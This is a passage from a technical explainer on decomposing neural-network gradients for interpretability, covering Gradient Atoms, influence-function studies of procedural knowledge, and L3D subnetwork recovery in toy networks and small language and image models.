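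The test is not fully independent of how the top examples were chosen. They were selected because their matrices contain a lot of $h_j h_j^{\top}$, and by the KL formula, a change along $h_j$ should affect such examples most. A high ratio therefore mainly confirms that the approximation and the recovery from the compressed space work. It also shows that the weights in that direction matter for those examples, but, as Matena and Raffel acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model runs a particular algorithm on them.

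They also used the components to study why examples in a prompt help. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of the film reviews correctly without examples and 91.6% with six. They built a classifier from the components that were active when the prompt had no examples, giving each component the label shared by at least 75% of its top examples. It scored 88.7%, and 89% of its answers matched those of the model with six examples. The model could evidently already tell good reviews from bad ones, and the examples in the prompt mostly taught it how to express that. However, the classifier needed the correct labels to determine what each component stood for. A classifier built from gradient clusters scored 84.8%.

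### Whether skills come in discrete units

The Fisher results are evidence against the assumption that each prediction depends on one skill, but they don't show whether skills are discrete. If skills were discrete, there would be a correct number of components, and Matena and Raffel didn't find one. On film reviews, the reconstruction loss for examples held out of the factorisation was 0.54 with 32 components, 0.40 with 512 and 0.36 with 2,048, where 1 is the loss with no components. As the number of components rose, a component for a general behaviour tended to split into several for specific versions of it.

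Indivisible quanta should eventually stop splitting, but the range tested may have been too small to reach that point. The method itself may also cause the splitting, since dictionary learning likewise breaks up hierarchies of concepts regardless of how a network uses them. Runs from different random starting points gave largely similar components, though they agreed less as the number of components grew. Projections to anywhere from 1,024 to 65,536 dimensions gave almost the same shares of label-related components, so it is less likely that ELREA did worse than GradientSpace because it used only 8,192.

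## Learning a sparse dictionary of training gradients

The Fisher factorisation could represent a French arithmetic problem as drawing on two skills at once, and a sparse dictionary can do the same with ordinary gradients. Gradient Atoms, which Rosser introduced in March 2026, represents each document's gradient as a weighted sum of a few atoms. The atoms may overlap, and the method learns them without labels.

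Gradient Atoms grew out of training data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a model's behaviour. Attribution methods normally score every training document against a behaviour the researcher has chosen, so a researcher who doesn't think to ask about bulleted lists won't learn which documents taught the model to write them. Gradient Atoms first looks for gradient directions that many documents share, and the researcher then works out what each one does.

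### The five steps

Rosser used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. Its LoRA adapter had rank 8 and covered the attention query and value matrices in each of the model's 34 layers. The data were 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

1. For each document $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the adapter's 2.2 million weights.
2. Find the gradient's coordinates along the EKFAC directions and divide each by the square root of its curvature. If $q_k$ is one of these directions and $\lambda_k$ its curvature, including any damping, the new coordinate is

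$$y_{ik} = \frac{q_k \cdot g_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

3. Learn 500 atoms $d_j$ of length one, and coefficients $a_{ij}$, by sparse dictionary learning. In its standard form this minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\lVert y_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j \lvert a_{ij} \rvert \Big)$$

4. Score each atom's coherence, which is how alike the gradients of its most strongly activating documents are. For $n$ such documents, the average cosine similarity over all pairs is

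$$\text{coherence} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i < i'} \cos(y_i, y_{i'})$$

5. Turn the atom back into a change to the adapter's weights, add it to the model at some strength, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

LoRA trains two small matrices for every matrix it adapts, so the adapter has $34 \times 2 \times 2 = 136$ matrices. By keeping 50 directions from each, step 2 reduces the 2.2 million entries to 6,800 and the whole table from 44 GB to 136 MB. Each coordinate still corresponds to a known direction in weight space, which step 5 requires and random projection would not preserve.

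Computing the gradients took 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs. The remaining steps ran on a CPU and took about 5 minutes for the projection, 15 for the dictionary and 5 for the coherence scores. Rosser gives the total as about 25 minutes, which excludes the curvature estimate, made in a separate pass over the full training set. The compute needed does not grow with the number of behaviours studied, but the method still needs a gradient for every document.

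### What the sparsity penalty does

Dictionary learning alternates between two steps, as k-means does. It first fixes the atoms and finds the best coefficients for each document. It then fixes the coefficients and moves each atom towards a weighted average, over the documents that use it, of the part of the gradient that the other atoms don't reconstruct. K-means is the special case in which every document uses exactly one atom with a coefficient of 1.

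The penalty $\alpha$ decides which atoms a document may use. Suppose there is only one atom, $d$, and it points broadly the same way as the document's vector $y$. The best coefficient is then

$$a = \max(d \cdot y - \alpha,\; 0)$$

Rosser scales gradients to length one, so $d \cdot y$ is a cosine similarity, and the atom gets no weight unless that similarity exceeds $\alpha$.

Rosser tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 and used 0.1. Under the formula, a penalty of 1.0 sets every coefficient to zero, because no cosine exceeds 1. Two random directions in 6,800 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012 in absolute value, so with a penalty of 0.01 a document could activate many atoms by chance. A penalty of 0.1 is about eight times that chance level. The sweep is coarse, though, and a value such as 0.05 or 0.2 could give a noticeably different dictionary.

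The penalty also affects how finely the atoms divide up the data. Suppose the atoms are the arithmetic direction $(1, 0)$ and the French direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the previous section, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The French arithmetic problem at $(0.89, 0.45)$ then gets a coefficient of 0.50 on each atom and contributes 0.106 to the total. With a third atom pointing exactly at French arithmetic, the problem needs only that atom, with a coefficient of 0.9, and contributes 0.095. The method will therefore give a common combination of skills its own atom whenever the dictionary has one to spare, so several atoms for one task may simply be a result of the penalty.

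### Fewer atoms than dimensions

Rosser's dictionary has 500 atoms for a space of 6,800 dimensions, whereas most dictionaries of activations have more atoms than dimensions. A dictionary of 5,000 or more atoms could give every document its own atom and reproduce each gradient perfectly with one coefficient, which would explain nothing. Learning more atoms than dimensions here would require far more than 6,800 documents. Dictionaries of activations can be larger because a language model produces an activation vector for every token, so there are many more vectors to learn from.

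The 500 atoms can span at most 500 of the 6,800 dimensions, so the dictionary loses any part of a gradient that lies outside their span. Principal component analysis with 500 components would reproduce the gradients at least as accurately, because it finds the best subspace of that size. But the dictionary's atoms don't have to be perpendicular, and each is active on only a small part of the data. The 50 most coherent atoms were active on an average of about 100 documents each, or 2% of the dataset.

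### What a coherence score means

A simple noise model makes the score easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues use it to correct their own comparisons between datasets. They treat each gradient in a group, scaled to length one, as a shared direction $\mu$ plus noise $\eta_i$ that is independent from one example to the next:

$$y_i = \sqrt{c}\; \mu + \sqrt{1-c}\; \eta_i$$

The noise terms cancel on average in the dot product of two different examples' gradients, so the average cosine similarity between the gradients is $c$. Coherence is then the share of each gradient's squared length that lies along the shared direction, and $\sqrt{c}$ is a typical document's cosine with that direction. The most coherent atom scored 0.725, which is a cosine of about 0.85. At a coherence of 0.1, the cosine is 0.32 and nine tenths of each gradient's squared length lies outside the shared direction.

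Of the 500 atoms, 43 scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. These scores are biased upward because the documents come from the top of each atom's own list and so must resemble it to some degree. A low score could mean that the atom is noise, or that it is a real but minor part of what the model learns from those documents.

### What the atoms represent

Rosser named the 50 most coherent atoms by reading the 20 documents that activated each one most. The table shows some of them.

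| Rank | Documents | Coherence | Active documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivia with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 5 | Sorting items into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |
| 8 | Multi-step arithmetic and unit conversions | 0.395 | 182 |
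| 9 | Code, translations and set operations | 0.298 | 49 |
| 14 | Replies that ask for missing input | 0.230 | 57 |
| 16 | Code in Python, C++ and other languages | 0.201 | 25 |
| 23 | Essays and other long texts | 0.154 | 45 |
| 34 | Mathematical word problems | 0.118 | 37 |
| 38 | Refusal when the input is unclear | 0.111 | 47 |
| 41 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |
| 50 | General knowledge questions | 0.084 | 129 |

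The atoms correspond to types of task much more than to topics. None of the 50 is about cooking, history or medicine, although an instruction dataset normally covers many such subjects. The closest to a topic is an atom for answers about science and mathematics facts.

A single task is often split across several atoms. Arithmetic has four, for simple sums, multi-step problems, word problems, and calculations such as greatest common factors. At least five atoms are mainly about code, and three about grammar. Kim and colleagues' noise model suggests a way to check such splits. If simple and multi-step arithmetic were one direction, the average cosine similarity between documents from one atom and documents from the other should be $\sqrt{0.643 \times 0.395} \approx 0.50$. A much lower value would mean that training on the two sets of documents changes the model in partly different ways.

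Coherent atoms are not always easy to name. The ninth-ranked atom mixes code, translations and set operations, and others have descriptions as vague as "neutral informational answers". Rosser does not compare the descriptions with a baseline like Matena and Raffel's random groups, so it is unclear how often a reader would find a theme in 20 unrelated documents. The Gradient Atoms results come from one model and one dataset, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

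### Task or answer format

The names in the table could describe tasks, but many also describe the form of the answer. Yes/no questions get one-word replies, and trivia questions get a word or a number. Kim and colleagues found that gradients tend to follow the answer format more than the task, so some of the atoms may represent answer formats rather than tasks. However, Kim and colleagues did not test Gradient Atoms.

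The yes/no atom illustrates the problem. When the model is undecided between the two words, a question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" push the scores in opposite directions, like the two tokens in the worked example of the first section. If the atom's top documents include both answers, something other than the choice between the words must make the group coherent. One candidate is the push towards a one-word answer, since a chat model would otherwise tend to explain itself.

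Kim and colleagues also found signs of format in the data selected by LESS, an existing method that chooses fine-tuning examples by comparing their gradients with those of a target benchmark. They examined the 5% of examples that LESS selected from a pool of about 270,000 for three benchmarks, none of which had any data in the pool. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common for a benchmark that calls for step-by-step reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a benchmark with short answers. A rule-based program sorted the examples by format and agreed with human labels on 27 of the 30 examples checked.

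This does not settle what the atoms represent. Kim and colleagues compared gradients without rescaling them by curvature, and format may well lie in high-curvature directions, which rescaling shrinks. They also used gradients from nearly all the model's weights, while Rosser used only a LoRA adapter on attention. The atoms also separate some tasks whose answers look alike, such as simple arithmetic and trivia with numeric answers. A test would be to write the same arithmetic problems in several formats and check whether the arithmetic atom stays active on all of them.

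A model may also learn a task and its format together. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that training on a task in one format can raise accuracy in that format by more than 40 percentage points and leave accuracy in other formats almost unchanged. The effect appeared across random seeds and three model architectures. If skills are tied to formats in this way, "arithmetic with a bare number as the answer" could accurately describe what the model learns. Shortening this to "arithmetic" would wrongly imply that the model could use the skill in any format.

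### The link to procedural knowledge

According to Rosser, the finding that atoms follow tasks more than topics is consistent with earlier work on how language models learn to reason. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that solves a simple mathematics problem is repeating answers it has seen or applying a procedure. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. They used influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to the model's answers.

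Documents that helped with one reasoning question tended to help with others of the same type. The scores of the 5 million documents correlated strongly between these questions in three of the four combinations of model and task, while most pairs of factual questions had no such correlation. One would expect this if the model learns a procedure, such as how to find a slope, from many documents and then applies it to whatever numbers it gets. Relative to the amount of text the model had to produce, each document also mattered less for reasoning than for recalling facts.

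The content of the influential documents is consistent with this. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question among its 500 most influential documents, and also counted partial answers that together gave the full one. With the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found answers to 30% of factual questions and no reasoning questions. Many of the missing reasoning steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence. By contrast, documents showing how to calculate a slope in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

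There is a mathematical connection between these correlations and the atoms. An influence score is, up to sign, the dot product of two gradients after division by the square root of curvature:

$$\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L = \big(H^{-1/2}\,\nabla f\big) \cdot \big(H^{-1/2}\,\nabla L\big)$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the question's answer, $L$ is the loss on a document and $H$ is the curvature. If the documents' gradients have about the same spread in every direction after rescaling, the correlation between two questions' scores is roughly the cosine similarity of the questions' rescaled gradients. Questions that share a procedure therefore have similar gradients, and a sparse dictionary would turn a group of such gradients into an atom.

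The two studies agree only on a general pattern, and neither replicates the other. Ruis and colleagues looked only at pretraining documents and excluded fine-tuning, whereas Rosser's documents are fine-tuning examples. A procedure that a model learned from millions of web pages and code files may differ from what it learns from 5,000 short instruction examples. Ruis and colleagues also covered only the MLP layers, and Rosser covered only attention.

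Ruis and colleagues did more to rule out surface similarity by repeating the analysis on control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. They mostly found no correlation for these controls, though the formatting of the reasoning steps seemed to drive part of the correlation for the real questions. A matching control for Gradient Atoms would use documents that look like arithmetic exercises but need no calculation.

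Their main limitation is that the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models had trained on, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, since the influential documents they found were plainly relevant to the questions. A larger search was impractical because ranking the training data for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining, and memory limited them to about 80 questions. A dictionary avoids the limit on questions, but the arithmetic direction has to be found without any signal that arithmetic matters.

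### Turning an atom back into weights

An atom is a list of 6,800 numbers, one for each EKFAC direction. To change the model, the researcher has to turn it into a direction in the adapter's weights, and there are two natural ways to do this. Both add up the directions $q_k$, weighted by the atom's entries $d_k$, but they treat the curvature differently:

$$w_{\text{gradient}} = \sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\; d_k\, q_k, \qquad w_{\text{update}} = \sum_k \frac{d_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}\; q_k$$

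Multiplying by the square root of curvature undoes step 2 and gives back a piece of the original gradient. Dividing by it a second time instead gives the weight change that an influence function would predict.

Multiplying an atom by the square root of the curvature and dividing by it can give vectors that point in very different directions. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the atom is $(0.71, 0.71)$. Multiplying gives $(7.1, 0.71)$, which is almost entirely in the steep direction, and dividing gives $(0.071, 0.71)$, which is almost entirely in the flat one. The cosine similarity between these results is only 0.20. A second atom, $(0.71, -0.71)$, is perpendicular to the first, but the cosine between the two atoms is 0.98 after multiplication and −0.98 after division. Someone who multiplies might conclude that two unrelated atoms have the same effect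 on the model, because both vectors mostly move the same steep weight.

Dividing is better justified for steering. To first order, a weight change $w$ changes the loss on the atom's documents by $\sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\, d_k w_k$. By the KL formula of the previous section, it changes the model's predictions across all inputs by about $\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2$ on average. For a fixed average change in predictions, the effect on the atom's documents is largest when $w_k$ is proportional to $d_k / \sqrt{\lambda_k}$, which is the divided version. In the example, its effect is 1.4 times that of the multiplied version for the same average change in predictions. The advantage shrinks if the curvature estimates are poor.

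Subtracting the atom's direction should make the model behave more like the atom's documents, as in gradient descent, and adding it should suppress that behaviour.

### Steering with atoms

Rosser tested five atoms by adding their directions to the weights and measuring how often the model showed the corresponding behaviour. The share of answers with bulleted lists rose from 33% to 94%, and systematic refusal fell from 50% to 0%. Each result is the best of ten settings. This selection would inflate the apparent effect even if the atom did nothing, but it is hard to attribute a 61-point shift to selection alone.

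Rosser also states that all five behaviours fell to near zero in the suppressing direction, but code generation fell only to 28%. This could be because code has several atoms, so removing one leaves the others in place. If so, removing a single atom would not always be enough to remove a behaviour completely.

Coherence did not predict which atoms steered well. The atom for bulleted lists ranked 41st, with a coherence of 0.103. The noise model explains how a weak score and a strong effect can go together. The average of $n$ gradients with coherence $c$ has the following cosine with the direction they share:

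$$\sqrt{\frac{n c}{n c + 1 - c}}$$

For the 143 documents on which the bulleted-list atom was active, this is 0.97, assuming that they all share the direction to the same degree as the top ones. A dictionary atom also pools many documents, though it is not a plain average, so its direction can be accurate even if each document is mostly about something else. Discarding atoms whose coherence is below a cut-off, such as 0.1, could therefore remove useful steering directions.

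The behaviours also differ in how easy they are to change. Whether an answer is a bulleted list depends largely on the first few tokens, so slight steering at the start can change the whole answer. A sum is correct only if its digits are correct, and an instruction-tuned model can presumably already do simple sums, so steering can add little. The atoms with the highest coherence mostly describe short answers, where steering may have little room to change the output.

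A high rate of bulleted lists doesn't show that the lists are good, since a strong push along one direction can also make answers incoherent, as it did in Grant and colleagues' experiment. A selectivity test like Matena and Raffel's would check that bulleted lists increase where they are suitable and that arithmetic, for example, stays as accurate.

A direction that can steer a model also does not necessarily control how the model learns. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* removed the gradient directions that different tasks shared for a given format from each weight update, to try to make the model learn skills it could use in other formats. The paper reports that this did not work, and that the gradients before training did not predict which combinations of task and format would fail to transfer. Steering, by contrast, changes the behaviour of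 a trained model that can already write lists or refuse. Its success with Gradient Atoms fits the view that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses abilities it already has, but five behaviours in one model are too few to test that view.

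## Recovering subnetworks from gradients

Gradient Atoms describes what a set of documents would teach a model. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues introduced in April 2025, uses gradients to study what a trained model already does. It looks for subnetworks, which are low-rank directions in weight space that matter for some inputs and hardly at all for others. Nobody knows the true subnetworks of a real model, so most of the evidence for L3D comes from toy networks whose subnetworks are known.

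### Why different inputs should use different weights

Many different settings of a large network's weights give the same low loss, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss, a property called degeneracy. Chrisman and colleagues reason that even more directions should leave the loss unchanged on any one part of the dataset than on the whole. For example, changing the weights that complete "Once upon a" may not affect the loss on a recipe.

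In a network with two weights that computes $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, both weights matter for the dataset as a whole. But when $x_2 = 0$, changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the output, so the second entry of the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The gradients for different inputs therefore show which weights affect the output for each input. Here each subnetwork is a single weight, but in a real network each one would combine many weights, and the method has to find those combinations.

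The ordinary prediction loss works poorly here because its gradient almost vanishes wherever the model already predicts well. L3D uses the divergence from a random reference output, described in the second section. For a language model, this is the KL divergence. If the reference output replaces the usual training target, the backward vector at the top of the network is the model's probabilities minus the reference probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Barcelona", "Paris" and "the" probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on one text, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the reference text. The backward vector is then $(0.6, 0, -0.6)$, and the gradient shows which weights would move probability from "Barcelona" to "the".

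This choice limits what L3D can find. A weight change that would push the output towards something the model never produces on the data contributes little to any of these gradients. For this reason, Chrisman and colleagues ask whether their definition of a circuit is too restrictive.

### The objective

Let $W_0$ be the model's weights, $x_i$ an input and $x_r$ its randomly chosen partner. The vector to decompose is

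$$g_i = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x_i, W),\, f(x_r, W_0)\big)\Big|_{W = W_0}$$

where $f$ is the model and $D$ the divergence. L3D learns two matrices. The encoder $V^{\text{in}}$ turns a gradient into one coefficient per subnetwork, and the decoder $V^{\text{out}}$ turns coefficients back into a gradient. Its columns are the subnetworks. With $\Lambda$ standing for the step that sets all but the largest coefficients to zero, training minimises

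$$\frac{\lVert g - V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Training repeats these steps, and the model's own weights never change:

1. Take a batch of inputs and pick a random partner for each.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each pair.
3. Multiply the gradients by $V^{\text{in}}$ to get the coefficients.
4. Compare the absolute values of all the coefficients in the batch, keep the largest 10% and set the rest to zero.
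5. Multiply by $V^{\text{out}}$ and compute the loss above.
6. Update both matrices to reduce the loss, then rescale each subnetwork to length one.

Step 4 selects coefficients across the whole batch. With 32 pairs and 10 subnetworks there are 320 coefficients, and it keeps the 32 largest, an average of one per pair. A pair that involves several subnetworks can keep several coefficients, while a pair with nearly identical outputs has a tiny gradient and may keep none.

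The encoder is separate from the decoder because subnetworks can overlap. Suppose the two subnetworks are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier arithmetic and French example, and a gradient is twice the second, $(1.2, 1.6)$. Its dot products with the two subnetworks are 1.2 and 2, which wrongly suggests that both are in use. An encoder with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ gives the correct coefficients, 0 and 2.

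Coefficients can be negative, because the partner's output may lie on either side of the model's own. A subnetwork's sign is therefore arbitrary, and a researcher who wants to strengthen a behaviour must try both directions. L3D also lacks a curvature correction like Rosser's, so weights with large gradients can dominate the result.

### Why the directions have low rank

L3D uses low-rank subnetworks partly to save storage. A full-rank subnetwork is as large as the part of the model under study, and L3D stores each one twice, in the encoder and in the decoder. For a 250 by 250 weight matrix and 100 subnetworks, this comes to 12.5 million numbers. Chrisman and colleagues reduce this with a Tucker decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of a tall thin matrix, a small square one and a short wide one. At rank 25, each copy of a subnetwork takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500, and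 at rank 1 it takes 501. Tucker decomposition also works for the four-dimensional weight arrays in image networks.

They also expect the true subnetworks to have low rank. A matrix of rank $r$ can respond to at most $r$ independent directions in its input, and a circuit that is active only on certain inputs should need only a few features. If some circuits need a high rank, L3D would have to split them or miss part of them.

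### What the error percentages mean

Chrisman and colleagues report the objective itself as the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of the gradient that the chosen subnetworks fail to reproduce, divided by the length of the whole gradient. A perfect reconstruction scores 0%, and one that returns only zeros scores 100%.

Studies of activations usually report the share of variance explained, which uses squared lengths, so their numbers are not directly comparable to an error measured in length. A 40% error leaves out about $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the gradient's squared length, and the reconstruction's cosine similarity with the gradient must be at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.92$.

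L3D can reproduce gradients with low error even when its subnetworks are wrong. If it kept every coefficient, any set of directions spanning the same space would reproduce the gradients equally well. Only the limit on the number of coefficients favours one set over another, so L3D needs to be tested on cases where the correct subnetworks are known.

### Four networks with known answers

The toy networks' inputs are mostly zero, so each example should use only a few subnetworks. The table gives the expected number of subnetworks for each network and the result.

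| Toy network | Expected subnetworks | Subnetworks allowed | Rank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 | 5 | 1 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Correlated input groups | 6 | 8 | 3 | plotted only |
| Squaring | 5 | 5 | 2 | 32% |

The first is Elhage and colleagues' network, which stores five features in two dimensions and then restores them. L3D found five subnetworks that each store and restore one feature, and their directions were nearly parallel to the network's own. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are active together. They expect the error to shrink in larger networks, which have more room for nearly perpendicular directions.

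This test is easy in one respect because the subnetworks do not overlap in weight space, although the feature directions overlap in the two-dimensional hidden layer. The weights that carry feature 1 into the hidden layer and out to output 1 are not used for any other feature.

Real networks probably reuse their weights, so Chrisman and colleagues built a network with "circuit superposition". It has 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and learns to compute $AX$, where $X$ is the input and $A$ is a 10×10 matrix of random coefficients between 0 and 3. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the weights leading to it have to hold information about all ten of its coefficients. Different inputs therefore share these weights.

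L3D found ten subnetworks, each strongly tied to one input. Chrisman and colleagues estimated the coefficients in $A$ by multiplying the weights along each subnetwork's path from its input to each output. The estimates matched the true values with an $r^2$ of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 3, this leaves a typical error of about 0.25 after rescaling. The error on the gradients was 6.4%, lower than for the first network, as predicted for a larger hidden layer. But keeping 10% of the coefficients allowed an average of one subnetwork per pair here and only half of one in the first network, so the larger hidden layer may not be the only reason.

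The next network has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are always active together. Each subnetwork should therefore handle one whole group and have rank 5. Chrisman and colleagues allowed eight subnetworks because training with only six often got stuck at a poor solution. Six of the eight matched the groups, and no example used the other two.

L3D did not recover the rank. Subnetworks of rank 1 reproduced the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5, and runs at different ranks found similar groups. This may be because each active input is a random number between 0 and 1, so the five inputs in a group vary around the same average. The direction that weights all five equally captures about 80% of their squared length, which leaves little for the other four ranks to add.

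The last network has four hidden layers of ten neurons and learns to square each of its five inputs. Unlike the others, it computes a smoothly curved function, so its gradients change as the weights change. L3D found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to keeping only 10% of the coefficients in every experiment, which allows an average of half a subnetwork per pair. The superposition network had a lower error under the same limit, so the curvature of the squaring network could also be responsible.

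They also varied the number of subnetworks for the squaring network, this time at rank 1. With three, L3D picked out three of the five inputs and ignored the other two instead of blending all five. With 10 and 15, the error fell, and the extra subnetworks were either dead or tied to an input that already had one. L3D therefore kept the inputs apart however many subnetworks it was given, but the number of subnetworks it returned was not a count of the network's true parts.

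### Small slopes and large steps

L3D computes every gradient at the model's current weights. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny weight changes, so a subnetwork that looks irrelevant to an input might still affect the model's output on that input after a large change. For example, suppose a path through two layers contributes $a \times b \times x$ to an output, and both weights, $a$ and $b$, are zero. The gradient with respect to each weight is zero because the other weight is zero, so a gradient method would measure no effect on this path from a direction containing both weights. But moving both weights by 0.1 adds $0.01x$ to the output, and moving both by 1 adds $x$.

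Chrisman and colleagues tested for this by moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along one subnetwork $v$ and computing the new outputs:

$$f(x,\; W_0 + \delta v)$$

They did this for 1,000 inputs on the superposition network. Moving along the subnetwork for feature 1 mainly affected the outputs for inputs that contained feature 1, and slightly affected the outputs for inputs whose directions interfere with it. A large enough step completely switched off the computation for a feature.

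The squaring network was a harder test because it has more layers and curved activation functions. Each subnetwork again had a large effect on the output for its own input and a small effect on the others. Very large steps began to change unrelated outputs, but the relevant ones still changed far more. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the parameters along several subnetworks at once, each output responded mainly to its own subnetwork. Switching a computation off was not as simple as in the superposition network.

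These results suggest that local gradients can identify directions that stay selective over a useful range. But the squaring network is tiny, and its five tasks share only the weights. Chrisman and colleagues did not run the perturbation test on a real model, where the tasks are related and a path unused on one input might matter a lot after a large change.

They suspect that local gradients work this well because large models have more weights than they need, which would put these models in wide, flat regions where gradients change slowly. If a future training method packed subnetworks together more tightly, this advantage might disappear, and the assumption that only a few subnetworks are active on each input might no longer hold.

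### One block of a language model

TinyStories-8M is a language model with about eight million weights, trained on simple children's stories. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one of its attention blocks, choosing it partly because attention has been difficult for sparse dictionaries of activations. They also wanted a block from the middle of the model, between the layers closest to the input words and those closest to the prediction. (Their main text calls it block 7, but their list of weights comes from block 4, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.)

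They used 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each and 100 subnetworks, each with rank 25 in every weight matrix, about a tenth of the matrix's width. By the lemma from the Backward Lens, the gradient of a 16-token text has rank at most 16, so the rank limit of 25 cannot have prevented L3D from reproducing any one text's gradient. The error was 40%, and they think this could be because they used only 100 subnetworks.

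To interpret a subnetwork, they ran the model on another 10,000 texts and listed the texts with the largest average coefficients, using ten partners per text. They also listed the words whose scores would change fastest if the weights moved along the subnetwork. One subnetwork's top texts all ended in "Thank", and the word most affected was always "you". Another subnetwork's top texts ended in phrases such as "Tom shook his", and the word most affected was "head". A third responded to "Lily and" or "Anna and", and affected the names of other characters.

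Chrisman and colleagues say they cherry-picked the ten subnetworks in their main table, but they list the others in an appendix. They judge that most have a recognisable meaning, such as a common phrase, a point of grammar or a character mentioned earlier. Nobody rated them independently or compared them with random groups of texts. Such a comparison would be especially useful because the stories repeat the same phrases so often that some unrelated texts would look alike.

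The full list also contains apparent duplicates. At least four subnetworks have top texts that mostly end in "did" or "does", with "not" as the most affected word. They might differ in a way that the top texts do not show, or L3D might have split one mechanism into several, as it did with the squaring network when it had more subnetworks than it needed. One subnetwork, by contrast, is active on 41% of the inputs, and its top texts end in "park", "books" or "wanted", which have little obvious in common.

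### One block of an image model

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed a convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier, into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. The error was 23%, much lower than for the language model, but 40% of the subnetworks were dead. The others seemed to respond to certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects, although many were hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that identifying the pixels each subnetwork responds to might help, since a subnetwork could be detecting a shape that is not obvious from the whole image. They again chose which ten subnetworks to display.

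The comparison between the two models is a reason to be cautious about using reconstruction error to measure interpretability. But it is a loose one, because the models and data differ and Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning for either model. They describe both results as preliminary and mainly qualitative.

### Splitting the weights instead

L3D's subnetworks reproduce gradients but need not sum to the model's weights. A related family of methods splits the weights into parts that sum to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which uses gradients to choose the most important parts for each input and trains those parts to reproduce the model's output. Each part is as large as the whole model, so the method needs a lot of memory.

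In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) use rank-1 parts and drop the gradients, which they consider an unreliable guide to importance. A small network learns to predict which parts the main network doesn't need for a given input, and training shrinks those parts by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. On the five-feature superposition network, the parts matched the true directions almost exactly.

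In the largest test so far, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). These matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. The rest, which they left out, belong to the table that converts between words and vectors. Instead of relying only on random choices, they searched for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unneeded parts. The decomposition has about 10,000 active parts, and an average token uses 205 of them. Depending on how the unneeded parts were removed, the loss ranged from 2.84 to 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original model. But the decomposition broke down under longer searches for damaging combinations, with the KL divergence from the original output rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160.

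Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the compute by separating only the parts that handle chosen inputs. They report removing and rewriting memorised sequences in a 12-block model with negligible side effects. No comparable test of L3D on every layer of a language model seems to have appeared by October 2026. Both approaches also have difficulty with circuits that every input uses. Chrisman and colleagues leave open whether such "scaffolding" belongs in a decomposition. In a comment on the forum post *Interpreting language model parameters*, one of the researchers says their method would struggle to separate several such circuits in the same layer.

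## Decomposing what a whole training run changed

L3D takes its gradients from a finished model, but researchers can also decompose the updates that produced it. They start from either the time series of updates, a table with one row per training step, or the total difference between the weights before and after training, which is the sum of those rows. Anyone can compute the total difference for a published model and its published base.

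### The singular value decomposition of each object

Let $\theta_t$ be the vector of all the network's weights at step $t$, and $r_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ the update. With the updates as the rows of a matrix $R$, SVD again gives $R = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and each update is exactly

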